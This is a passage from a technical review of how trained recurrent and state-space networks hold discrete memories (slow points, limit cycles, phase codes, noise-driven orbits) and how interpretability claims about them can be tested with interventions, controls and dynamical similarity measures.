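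Chung and colleagues trained a wider range of models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and measured the longest sequences, up to 1,000 tokens, on which accuracy stayed at 90% or more. Each cell gives the best one-layer and two-layer results:

| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Permutations of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 200, 300 | 100, 100 | failed, 60 |
| Mamba, range −1 to 1 | 1,000, 1,000 | 100, 200 | 100, 200 |
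| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000, 1,000 | failed, 100 | failed, 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000, 1,000 | 400, 200 | 400, 200 |
| Plain tanh network | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Parity is the easiest of the three because an error along the stored direction only changes sign with each 1. The readout is correct if the error stays smaller than the margin.

To see why the linear models failed on longer sequences, Chung and colleagues compared the spread of hidden states that represent the same value with the smallest distance between the average states for different values. Across models trained on permutations of three objects, the point at which this ratio passed one half predicted how long a sequence a model could handle before failing, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. When they added noise to the hidden state, the tanh network reduced the resulting error by several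 orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The Mamba models also reduced it, but only because their whole state decays, which weakens the stored value too.

A model can pass a test at moderate lengths even if it cannot do the task at every length. One diagonal layer with real eigenvalues cannot track permutations of three objects indefinitely, yet such a model passed at length 100. A model can also fail a test that its architecture could pass with the right weights. Shakerinava and colleagues wrote down weights with which a two-layer AUSSM tracks permutations of three objects at any length, but after ordinary training on up to 60 tokens, no such model reached 90% accuracy at length 100. When training started close enough to the known solution, the model worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

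Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) likewise found in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* that models initialized from an extracted state machine trained two to five times faster than randomly initialized ones. They also proved that a linear model can reproduce any finite-state machine exactly. But the input in their construction already encodes the current state along with the new symbol, so the proof does not show that the recurrence can track the state by itself.

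Dubinin and colleagues found that DeltaProduct with four reflections failed on permutations of five objects with limited data but succeeded with more. All the models compared in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), including Mamba-3, had low accuracy on this task at length 512 after training at length 128.

How large language models use these abilities is less clear. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Those with the wider eigenvalue range predicted code and mathematical text better than the originals and did about equally well on general language tasks. The improvement on code does not show that the models track variables with reflections. One could test this by recording β while a model reads a program that repeatedly swaps two variables, then changing β at a swap to see whether the model confuses their values.

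## Memories that are not fixed points, and differences between trained networks

Linear recurrent models have no separate attractors, yet some track discrete states for hundreds of steps. Networks of tanh or ReLU units can form an attractor for every stored value, but training often produces a different solution. A network only has to keep the stored values distinguishable until they are used, and it can do so while its hidden state drifts, circles or responds to noise. A search for fixed points in such a network may find fewer than there are stored values, or only ones that the network never visits.

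### A slow drift towards a shared resting state

A linear unit with weight 0.99 on itself has only one fixed point, at 0. If a pulse sets the unit to 1 or −1, it is at 0.605 or −0.605 after 50 steps, so its sign gives the stored bit. The unit therefore works as a one-bit memory on a task with a 50-step delay, even though both values decay to 0. After 500 steps it is within 0.007 of 0, and a little noise can reverse the sign.

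Many larger networks work in a similar way, as Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) found in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*. They trained 1,524 tanh networks on a task with two noisy stimuli separated by a delay, so the network had to remember the first stimulus to respond correctly after the second. To find out how each network did this, they stopped the trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input. There were four outcomes:

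| What the hidden state did | Name of the mechanism | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed where it was | Direct fixed point | 703 |
| Moved to a different fixed point, the same one for every stimulus | Indirect fixed point | 534 |
| Approached a limit cycle (a repeating loop of states that attracts its neighbours) | Limit cycle | 182 |
| Approached a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | Mixed | 105 |

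Only 46% of the networks therefore held the memory in resting states. In one indirect network, the region that Ghazizadeh and Ching examined contained a single fixed point, which represented neither the stimulus nor the response. The continuous-time Jacobian there had many eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, so displacements in many directions faded slowly. In a direct network, the eigenvalues at the memories were further from the axis, so displacements faded quickly. This difference fits the formula for the Jacobian of a tanh network, because direct networks had more saturated units.

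The two mechanisms differ at longer delays. Direct networks still worked when the delay was five times its usual length. Indirect networks worked up to twice the usual delay, but beyond that they gradually lost the memory of the stimulus.

Indirect networks were much more robust to noise added to the first stimulus. This is compatible with the idea that attractors protect a memory, because the noise arrived while the network was still forming the memory. If noise pushes the state into the wrong basin of attraction, the attractor preserves the error, as Ghazizadeh and Ching saw in the direct networks. The result provides little evidence about noise that disturbs the hidden state later, during the delay.

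In indirect networks, units that peaked in activity one after another had stronger connections with each other, which suggests a chain that passes activity along. Direct networks had no such pattern, but their weights varied more in size. Initialization influenced which mechanism emerged. The outputs of these networks feed back into the hidden units, and strong feedback weights tended to produce direct networks, while weaker ones produced only indirect networks and limit cycles. The sparsity of the initial recurrent matrix made no significant difference.

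### Slow points or a cycle

In the delayed cue task, the hidden state cannot stay constant. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that networks either drifted past slow points or followed a limit cycle. They explain why a network learns one or the other with two models that each have one trainable number, r.

In the slow-point model, dx/dt = x² + r. If r is positive, there is no fixed point, but the state slows down near x = 0, where its speed is r. Passing through takes about π/√r time units, so r = 0.001 gives a delay of 99 and r = 0.00025 gives 199. If training takes r to zero or below, a fixed point appears and the state never passes through.

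In the cycle model, x = sin(2πrt), and the output switches on when x becomes negative. For a delay of 100 time units, r should be 1/200 = 0.005. If the trial ends after a ten-unit response, any r below 1/220 ≈ 0.00455 keeps the output off for the whole trial. Small changes in r then have no effect on the error, so training stops. An update that takes r about 9% below 0.005 is enough to cause this.

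Longer delays make both models harder to train, especially the slow-point model. The largest workable learning rate falls with the fourth or fifth power of the delay in the slow-point model, and with the second or third power in the cycle model. Doubling the delay therefore reduces it by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for a cycle. With a long delay or a high learning rate, a network may be able to learn only a cycle.

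Kurtkaya and colleagues tested this by training more than 35,000 networks on the delayed cue task. As predicted, slow points appeared at short delays, and longer delays favoured limit cycles. When the outputs also had to return to zero after the response, the networks learned only cycles, probably because a slow-point network tends to end at a fixed point where its output stays on, while a cycle returns the state to where it was before. The largest workable learning rate fell with roughly the 2.4th power of the delay in the original task, and the 1.6th power when the outputs had to return to zero.

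The mechanism can also change during training. One network with a rank-two recurrent matrix first learned a line of slow points, which then bent into a curve and finally became a limit cycle. Analysing this network earlier in training would have revealed a different mechanism.

### Facts in the phase or identity of a cycle

The three-slot tanh ring that repeats a list of three bits already stores information in cycles. Six of its eight lists lie on two cycles of three states each. One cycle contains the lists with one +1 and the other those with two, so which cycle the network is on gives the number of positive bits. The phase, or position along the cycle, gives the place of the bit that differs from the other two.

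Phase is a natural way to store a remainder after division. Suppose an undisturbed network goes round a cycle at a steady speed, an input of 1 moves it forward by 120°, and an input of 2 moves it forward by 240°. After the inputs 1, 1 and 2, it is 480° ahead of where it would have been without them, which is the same phase as 120° ahead. That phase represents 1, the remainder when the sum of the inputs, 4, is divided by 3.

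*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a trained network that does something very similar. The network received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and had to report whether 3 divides their sum. To show that it used phase, the study measured a phase response curve:

1. Run the network without input and measure the period of its cycle.
2. Start again and deliver one input pulse at a chosen phase.
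3. Compare the phase after the pulse with the phase of the undisturbed run, using the angle in the plane of the first two principal components.
4. Repeat this for other phases and for each possible input.

Each input shifted the phase by nearly the same amount no matter when it arrived, so the shifts added up. The final states formed three clusters, one for each remainder.

Phase is meaningful only relative to a timing reference. Every trial in this task began from the same state and lasted 50 steps, so the network always answered at the same point of the undisturbed cycle. Pals, Macke and Barak instead gave their networks an external reference oscillation in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles* (2024).

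The clock also affects error correction. In an autonomous continuous-time network, a limit cycle pulls back a state that leaves the cycle, but nothing corrects a push along the cycle. The state stays ahead or behind, and repeated pushes add up. If each phase locks to an external oscillation, the phases can be separate attractors, and the network can correct errors in phase too.

To use the identity of a cycle, a network needs several cycles. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks in which a pulse lasting 100 milliseconds selected one of four frequency bands. The network then had to keep oscillating in that band for more than four seconds. For two of the bands, a search in one network found an unstable fixed point near the average state of the oscillation. Each point had one pair of complex eigenvalues with modulus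 slightly above 1. The angle of such an eigenvalue gives the frequency:

f = |angle| / 360° × steps per second

At the first point, the angle was about 10° per step, which predicts 27.7 cycles per second at 1,000 steps per second. The free-running network oscillated at 26.6. At the second point, the prediction was 34.4 and the network oscillated at 32.0. The predictions are slightly too high, perhaps because the linear approximation is less accurate further from the fixed points. The task required rhythmic output, so this study does not show that networks tend to use cycles for memory.

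A network can also hold a memory while it drifts slowly towards a cycle. In *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021) trained networks to compare the frequencies of two signals. The networks stored the first frequency in the size of an oscillation, which slowly grew towards a single limit cycle. Reaching that cycle took about a dozen times as long as the first signal and the delay together. This memory is continuous, but a network could store a bit in the same way, with a small oscillation for one value and a larger one for the other.

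### Hidden states that depend on noise

A hidden Markov model is a finite-state machine that moves between its states at random and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain ReLU networks to imitate several such models. The simplest has two states and switches between them with 5% probability at each step, so each state lasts 20 steps on average. One state nearly always produces symbol 1, and the other nearly always produces symbol 3.

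Most of the analysis concerns 150-unit networks that received 100 independent random numbers at every step. This task has no single correct sequence of symbols, so training compared the distribution of the network's sequences with the distribution of the model's sequences.

Without input, the network always settled at a single fixed point. It therefore did not have a separate attractor for each state of the model, with noise occasionally pushing it from one to another. With random input, it moved in one direction around a closed orbit, whose radius grew in proportion to the variance of the input. The orbit contained slow zones, in which the network mostly produced one symbol.

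A fixed-point search with the input at zero misses this memory, because it removes the noise that sustains the motion. Torre and colleagues instead started many short runs from each location and measured the residency time, the average number of steps before the most likely symbol changed. This gave three kinds of region:

- In the slow zones, the residency time was more than 8 steps. Runs with different noise moved apart, and some left the zone while others stayed.
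- In the kick-zones just beyond them, it was between 2 and 8 steps. The Jacobian had a few unstable directions, which pushed the state away from the slow zone.
- In the transition regions, it was less than 2 steps. The state moved to the next slow zone along almost the same path whatever the noise.

For the two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the switches to six units they call kick neurons. Three start switches in one direction and three in the other. In a slow zone, their total input is well below zero, so the ReLU keeps them silent. In a kick zone, it is close to zero, and a little noise can activate them. In the weights, each group of three excites itself and inhibits the other. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

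Torre and colleagues then changed the activity of these units while keeping the starting state and the noise the same:

| Change | Result over 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The state stays in its current slow zone |
| Remove the noise that reaches them through the larger populations | The same |
| Double the activity of the kick neurons, or that noise | The state overshoots the opposite slow zone |
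| Change units outside the larger populations (control) | Switching continues |

The noise was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the difference. The control also makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of similar size would stop the switching. A stricter test would be to predict how much longer each state lasts when the activity of the kick neurons is reduced, for example by half.

Not every state of the model has its own slow zone. For models with three to five states in a row, the networks formed no additional slow zones and produced the intermediate probabilities by aligning the readout differently with the orbit. In the five-state model, even the longest-lasting states persist for only about two steps on average, so a separate slow zone for each would have little use. On models with more connections between states, the networks combined several orbits, each linking a pair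 of slow zones.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The best starting point is to run the network past the end of the delay, as Ghazizadeh and Ching did. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that networks with slow points and networks with limit cycles can produce the same activity during a trial and differ only afterwards.

1. Record several hidden states at the end of the delay for each stored value.
2. Remove the pulses and the noise, but keep any constant input that is normally present during the delay.
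3. Run the network until it settles or repeats itself. Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks show that this may take many times as long as a trial.
4. If the states for different values merge, compare the time this takes with the delay. Then repeat the run with the usual noise.
5. If the states keep moving, measure their period and check whether different values lead to the same cycle. If they do, compare their phases.

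| Mechanism | Typical result of a fixed-point search | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Resting states | A stable point for each value | The values stay apart, and each state comes to rest |
| Slow drift | Too few stable points, with slow eigenvalues or slow points | The values merge when the delay is long enough |
| Phase of a cycle | An unstable point with complex eigenvalues inside the cycle | Different values lead to the same cycle at different phases |
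| Identity of a cycle | Often an unstable point for each cycle | Different values lead to different cycles |
| Noise-driven motion | A single stable point at zero input | The values merge without noise but remain distinct for a time with it |

The search results are only a guide. For example, an unstable point with complex eigenvalues does not guarantee that a cycle surrounds it or that the network uses one.

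### Do networks trained on the same task agree?

The strongest evidence for agreement between trained networks comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues combined four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, including the 3-bit flip-flop.

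They compared the networks in two ways. The first measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks. On this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. The second compared graphs of the fixed points, ignoring the shape of the activity. For each fixed point, they started 100 runs a small distance away and recorded where the state went. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

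The comparison required graphs of equal size, so it left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the population, but they were also the most likely to differ from the rest. The agreement among the remaining networks is still impressive.

Other tasks give much more varied results. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 copies of a two-unit network to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten time units. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle there, and in others the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

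A linear network with two time steps shows how such differences can arise. If the recurrent matrix rotates the state by 45° per step, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707) and then to (0, 1). If it rotates the state by 225° per step, the state goes to (−0.707, −0.707) first but still ends at (0, 1). Both matrices give the same error if the error depends only on the final state, so the initial weights determine which one training finds.

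Turner and colleagues also trained 400 plain networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network had to remember the height of a pulse and compare it with that of a later pulse. Some networks held the height in slow points and others in limit cycles. In another, it had to reproduce a time interval. They reduced each network to a small graph of its long-term behaviour, and four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks. The most common solution in GRUs occurred in none of the 400 plain networks.

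The modular arithmetic study found similar variety. Some of its 90 networks had fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line, and another had a faster oscillation whose final states formed nine clusters.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on when a task requires an informative output. A flip-flop network must output its stored bits at every step, whereas their networks had to give an answer only at the end and so had more freedom in how they stored information until then. The other results fit this idea. Training on the modular arithmetic task scored only the last three steps, and in the delayed cue task the output during the delay is zero whichever cue came before.

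Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variation separately in the behaviour, dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. Larger networks and structural regularisation reduced the variation in all three. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights more different. So two networks can have the same arrangement of memories but dissimilar recurrent matrices, and a mechanism found in the dynamics of one network may depend on different weights in another.

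### Making training find another solution

Even when networks agree, the task may allow other solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, looked for them by training networks one after another and penalising each for resembling those before it. The error for the second network is

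L′ = L + λS

where L is the error on the task, λ is the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear map can predict the first network's activity from the second's. Before computing S, they remove the part of the activity that determines the output, because two networks that both solve the task must share it.

The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty instead measured how well the first network predicts the second, the second could keep the old solution in a few dimensions of its state space and fill the rest with irrelevant activity. The first network would then predict the second poorly even though the mechanism had not changed.

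For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks on the 3-bit flip-flop task, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. A linear map could predict any one network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. The two penalised networks were very different. One had no stable fixed points at the eight memories and seemed to use oscillations around unstable points. The other had a fixed point at each memory, but all eight were unstable. Their outputs were slightly less accurate than those of ordinary networks, although the second did moderately better when the noise was high.

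These two examples show that networks can do the flip-flop task without stable fixed points, but not how common such solutions are. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports a similar conclusion, based on changing the weights of trained networks. Agreement among ordinary networks must therefore come partly from how they were trained.

### What different costs favour

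Qian and Pehlevan explain one such preference in their 2026 paper on efficiency and robustness. Gradient descent favours small weights and persistent memories, whereas a penalty on activity leads to the chain-like networks that amplify a value late and are more sensitive to noise. Qian and Pehlevan also derive a limit on how far a linear network can reduce both its activity and its sensitivity to noise.

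Let x(t) be the hidden state after a stimulus of size 1, and let q(t) measure how strongly a small push to each unit at time t affects the final output. If the network reproduces the stimulus correctly, then x(t) · q(t) = 1 throughout the delay. When the activity is small, the output must therefore be more sensitive to pushes. Adding up the squared lengths of x and q over time gives an activity cost Eₓ and a noise sensitivity E_q, which satisfy

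Eₓ E_q ≥ τ²

where τ is the length of the delay. With a delay of 10 and an activity cost of 20, the noise sensitivity must be at least 5. Halving the activity cost raises this minimum to 10.

The exact limit does not hold for tanh networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off when they trained them to remember a single bit. With a large penalty on the weights, the networks stored the bit in two stable fixed points. When the weight penalty fell below a critical level relative to the activity penalty, these fixed points disappeared. The networks instead stored the bit in changing patterns of activity, and their recurrent matrices had a higher rank.

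This offers another reason for the agreement in the 2019 study. Maheswaranathan and colleagues penalised the weights in every combination they trained, so they did not test networks penalised mainly for activity. In Qian and Pehlevan's models of mouse motor cortex, an intermediate balance between the weight and activity penalties matched the recordings better than either extreme, so an ordinary trained network may be a poor guide to how the brain stores the same information.

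### What one network can show

Analysing a single network is enough to show that a mechanism is possible, but not that a task requires it, or even that the same training usually produces it. For example, the networks that imitate hidden Markov models show that a network can produce persistent discrete states without an attractor for each.

Repeating the training with new seeds addresses the second question. If five independently trained networks all use the same mechanism, up to 45% of such networks could still use another one, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 14% if 20 networks all use the same mechanism, and to just under 10% if 30 do. In Turner and colleagues' interval task, the less common types of solution together occurred in 7% of networks. At that rate, about 70% of samples of five networks would include none of them.

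Training networks from more random seeds only helps support claims about that training procedure. Kurtkaya and colleagues changed the mechanism by changing the learning rate or adding a short period at the end of the trial, and more seeds at the original settings would not have revealed the effect of these changes. To support a claim about the task itself, researchers need to vary these settings and the loss terms, and deliberately search for other mechanisms.

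## Testing whether the explanation is right

Training many copies of a network shows how common a mechanism is only if the explanation of each copy is correct. An explanation can fit recorded activity closely and still be wrong about how the network stores a bit, so it needs tests that it could fail. The table lists five such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
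|---|---|---|
| A simplified model reproduces held-out trajectories | The model summarises activity on similar inputs | Whether it is right anywhere else |
| The explanation predicts responses and errors on unusual inputs | It holds beyond the data behind it | Which units and weights are responsible |
| Moving the state along a named direction changes the named memory and no other | The direction can control that memory | Whether the network normally uses it |
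| Removing everything outside the mechanism leaves performance intact | The mechanism is sufficient in this network | Whether other parts could do the same job |
| A network built by hand from the explanation works | The explanation is complete enough to do the task | Whether the trained network works the same way |

The order is only a guide, since a sharp prediction about an unusual input can be better evidence than a careless intervention.

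### The five tests on a latch

The explanation of the one-unit latch with weight 2 is that the sign of the unit's state stores the bit, the state rests at ±0.9575, and zero is the boundary between the two memories.

The first test is easy to pass. When the inputs are single pulses of random size between −0.2 and 0.2, the linear approximation at the resting state accounts for about 98% of the variance in the next state. That approximation has only one resting state, so it cannot store a bit, but the pulses are too small to reveal this.

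In the second test, the explanation predicts that a single pulse switches the unit out of the upper memory only if it is stronger than about −1.915, the mirror image of the threshold for leaving the lower memory. A pulse of −1.90 must therefore fail and one of −1.93 must succeed, and both predictions hold. The Jacobian at the stored state predicts nearly the same result for both pulses, with the unit moving to 0.799 after the first and 0.797 after the second, then returning to 0.9575 in both cases.

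The explanation also applies to a different kind of input, two equal pulses in a row. These flip the bit only if each is below about −1.21, so two pulses of −1.20 must fail and two of −1.23 must succeed. The explanation also predicts mistakes. A pulse of −1.95 flips the bit from rest but not right after a strong positive pulse, so the network makes an error if the task requires a flip at that moment.

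The third test changes the hidden state directly. Setting the unit to 0.01 must preserve the bit, and setting it to −0.01 must flip it. Checking that no other memory changes requires a network with at least two memories. In a network of two unconnected latches, both at 0.9575, subtracting 1 from the first unit gives (−0.04, 0.96) and flips only the first bit. Moving the state a distance of 1.4 along the diagonal gives (−0.03, −0.03) and flips both. Either direction would pass a test that checked only the first bit.

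Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this property specificity. They measure it by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If each flipped bit counts equally, the first push scores 1 and the diagonal push scores 0.5.

The fourth test keeps the proposed mechanism and replaces all other activity with reference values. The opposite test removes the mechanism to see whether the network needs it, but this can mislead when the network has spare capacity. The four-unit latch with a rank-one recurrent matrix still stores its bit when any one unit is removed, so no single unit is necessary, even though the four together store the bit.

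The result also depends on the reference value. Suppose a latch has a constant bias of 0.6, and a second unit with a constant value of 0.6 feeds into it with weight −1, which cancels the bias. Setting the second unit to its mean changes nothing, but setting it to zero leaves the latch with a bias of 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.533 and destroys the lower memory. Testing with zero would therefore wrongly suggest that the second unit stores part of the bit.

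Building a network by hand tests whether the explanation leaves out anything essential, but different networks can do the same task. A latch with weight 3 also stores a bit, but a single pulse must be below about −2.98 to flip it from rest, so a pulse of −1.93 distinguishes the two latches. The most convincing hand-built network would therefore also make the trained network's errors. ARC's handcrafted AlgZoo networks don't reproduce those errors, since they were more accurate than the trained ones.

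### Networks whose answer is known

The five tests check an explanation of one network. Researchers can check the method that produced the explanation by applying it to a network whose mechanism they already know.

In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) provide such networks for testing methods that infer a circuit's dynamics from recordings of its activity. (A 2025 preprint introduced the collection as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*.) They train a network on a task, turn its hidden activity into simulated spikes, fit a second model to the spikes and compare it with the original network. The five tasks include the 3-bit flip-flop and a memory task in which the network stores a stimulus in the phase of an oscillation.

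The test on the flip-flop task used 35 fitted models with 2 to 64 hidden dimensions. The smallest missed part of the original network's activity. Larger models had more features in their hidden states that the original network did not have. The models whose stability best matched the original had 8 to 16 dimensions.

A model that fits better can give a worse explanation. On the phase-coded memory, larger models reproduced firing rates better, with R² rising from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of variance in their hidden states that the true hidden state could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fitted models suggested a code based on firing rates instead of phase, and the model with the best fit was the most misleading about the mechanism.

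The worst failures came when the models also had to infer the inputs. Some flip-flop models matched the true activity almost exactly but had none of the relevant fixed points, because their inferred inputs carried the memory instead. For example, a unit with no memory, whose value equals its current input, reproduces the latch perfectly if the inferred input stays at 0.9575 or −0.9575 for as long as the bit is unchanged. This problem can arise for someone who has only recordings, without the trained network and its real inputs.

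Success on a known network is also limited evidence. On an arm-reaching task, even a linear model seemed to capture the hidden activity, probably because every model received the true, constantly changing inputs, which already contained much of the structure. Versteeg and colleagues also warn that settings that recover the inputs of their flip-flop network are unlikely to suit other data. The known network should therefore resemble the unknown one in size, inputs and likely kind of memory.

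### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

Known answers and hand-built networks both raise the question of how to tell whether two networks work the same way. Their hidden states may have different sizes and shapes, so a direct comparison of activity can miss a shared mechanism. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how the states change over time:

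1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones, so that a single long vector describes a stretch of the trajectory.
3. Reduce these vectors to a fixed number of coordinates, and fit a matrix A that predicts each vector from the one before.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two networks' matrices most alike.

The distance is what remains after the last step:

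d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second step helps because nonlinear dynamics can look linear when one describes them with enough measurements.

Ostrow and colleagues applied dynamical similarity analysis to 240 networks of four architectures trained on the 3-bit flip-flop task. A comparison of shapes separated the architectures, but the dynamical distances between them were close to zero, in line with the similar fixed-point graphs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found. They also compared three types of noisy system, with two attractors, a line attractor or a single resting state, using inputs chosen to make the average trajectories match. The analysis still distinguished the types almost perfectly, because noise pushed the states off the average path and the systems responded differently. Telling two attractors from a line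 attractor matters for discrete memory because only the two attractors protect a stored bit from noise.

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) uses two test cases to check whether such measures respond to the activity that matters for a network's computation. A more serious objection concerns what the distance means. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, start from conjugacy, the usual definition of equivalent dynamics. Two systems f and g are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling φ of the states satisfies

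φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

so that relabelling before or after a step gives the same result. The relabelling need not be a rotation. The matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0.5), for example, describes the same linear system as the one with 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, in different coordinates. But no rotation or reflection brings the two matrices closer than 4.77. Ostrow and colleagues rescale the coordinates before fitting, which deals with linear relabellings like this one. It does not deal with curved ones.

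Godara and colleagues tested curved relabellings on simple systems that shrink towards a single resting state. Systems that were equivalent by construction came out 0.5 to 0.8 apart. An alternative method that searches only over valid relabellings never gave a distance above about 0.08, but they had supplied it with a family of relabellings that contained the correct one. For a trained network, nobody knows that family in advance. They also prove that systems that are not conjugate can match perfectly. A small or large distance therefore doesn't settle whether two networks are conjugate, but it is a reason to compare their fixed points and responses to pulses.

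Even truly conjugate networks can respond differently to the same input. The latches with weights 2 and 3 are conjugate without input, but a pulse of −1.93 flips only one of them. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* separates the recurrent dynamics from the effects of inputs before comparing them, which is closer to what we need to test memory.

### Interventions that work through dormant directions

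Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an interchange intervention can succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Interventions can therefore mislead, even though they seem safer than comparisons because researchers change the network and observe the result.

Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is x. Unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 varies with x but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

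If we now copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly even though it leaves unit 3 unchanged, because it uses the difference between the runs in unit 1 to change unit 2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model that had to choose between two names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each intervention removed. Intervening along a direction inside one layer removed 46.7%, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation. Replacing the layer's entire activity did not reduce the preference (−8%). By contrast, intervening along a direction in the model's main information stream removed 140.7%, reversing the preference,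 and still removed 127.5% after the same correction.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this correction can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the part of unit 3's direction that reaches the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

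This calculation does not rescale the vector to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction then passes too. A network with one linear output reads its hidden state along a single direction. The correction reduces every candidate to that direction, so all the candidates become the same. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. Their case therefore depends on the GPT-2 results.

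Those are also open to dispute. The 46.7% intervention changed the model's actual choice in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the choice, so a large shift from one part matters even if it rarely changes the outcome. Both points are reasonable, but the comparison with the whole layer still counts against the direction, because replacing everything in a layer that carries a piece of information should move that information too.

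In a recurrent network, the corresponding check is to find which part of a direction the recurrent, gate and readout weights use, and to measure how much normal hidden states vary along that part. If they hardly vary, the intervention has probably activated a dormant direction.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

An intervention can also succeed because the map that defines it is too flexible. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that some invertible map aligns any network with any algorithm, rests on five assumptions:

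- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs always lead to different hidden states;
- in every layer, some hidden state can produce each output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption can easily fail for discrete memory, because attractors make states with different histories converge. Two such states of the latch never merge in exact arithmetic, but in double precision about 20 steps at rest make them identical, and no map can then recover the difference.

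The experiments show that the problem remains even when the last assumption fails. Flexible maps aligned an algorithm for choosing between names with language models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. Flexible maps can also hide where a network stores information. For the same algorithms in a small three-layer network, linear maps worked much worse in the last layer, while nonlinear maps worked nearly perfectly in all three.

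In the language models, by contrast, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, because if the same search succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, not that a search can find it from limited data or that it works on new inputs, so success on held-out combinations of stored values is still evidence for the explanation.

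### Unnatural states and missing controls

A large push can flip a bit through a connection that is too weak to flip it alone in normal use. Suppose a tanh unit feeds the latch with weight −0.5. The unit's value stays between −1 and 1, so it changes the latch's input by at most 0.5 in either direction. This is below the limit of 0.533, so the unit can't flip the bit on its own. But if a researcher sets the unit to 5 for one step, the latch receives −2.5 and flips. This shows that the connection exists, but doesn't establish that the network uses it to write bits.

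Copying values from real runs avoids such extreme numbers but may still produce an impossible combination. In the three-unit network, every state that an input can produce has the form (x, 0, x). The misleading intervention breaks this pattern by giving (3, 2, 1), but so does copying unit 3, which really carries the signal and gives (1, 0, 5). An unusual state is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not refute the explanation. Recurrent networks allow a further check, which is to keep running them after the intervention. If the memory has really changed, the state should settle where it normally does for the new value and stay there for the rest of the delay.

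Controls show whether the result is specific to the proposed mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every removal with removing random parts of the same size, and the method with simple baselines such as random directions, principal components and single units. In a 100-unit version of the rank-one latch, a push slightly longer than 9.575 along the memory direction flips the bit. A random push of that length typically moves κ, the number that holds the bit, by about 0.19, a tenth of the change needed to flip it. If random pushes flipped the bit as often as pushes along the memory direction, that direction would have no special role.

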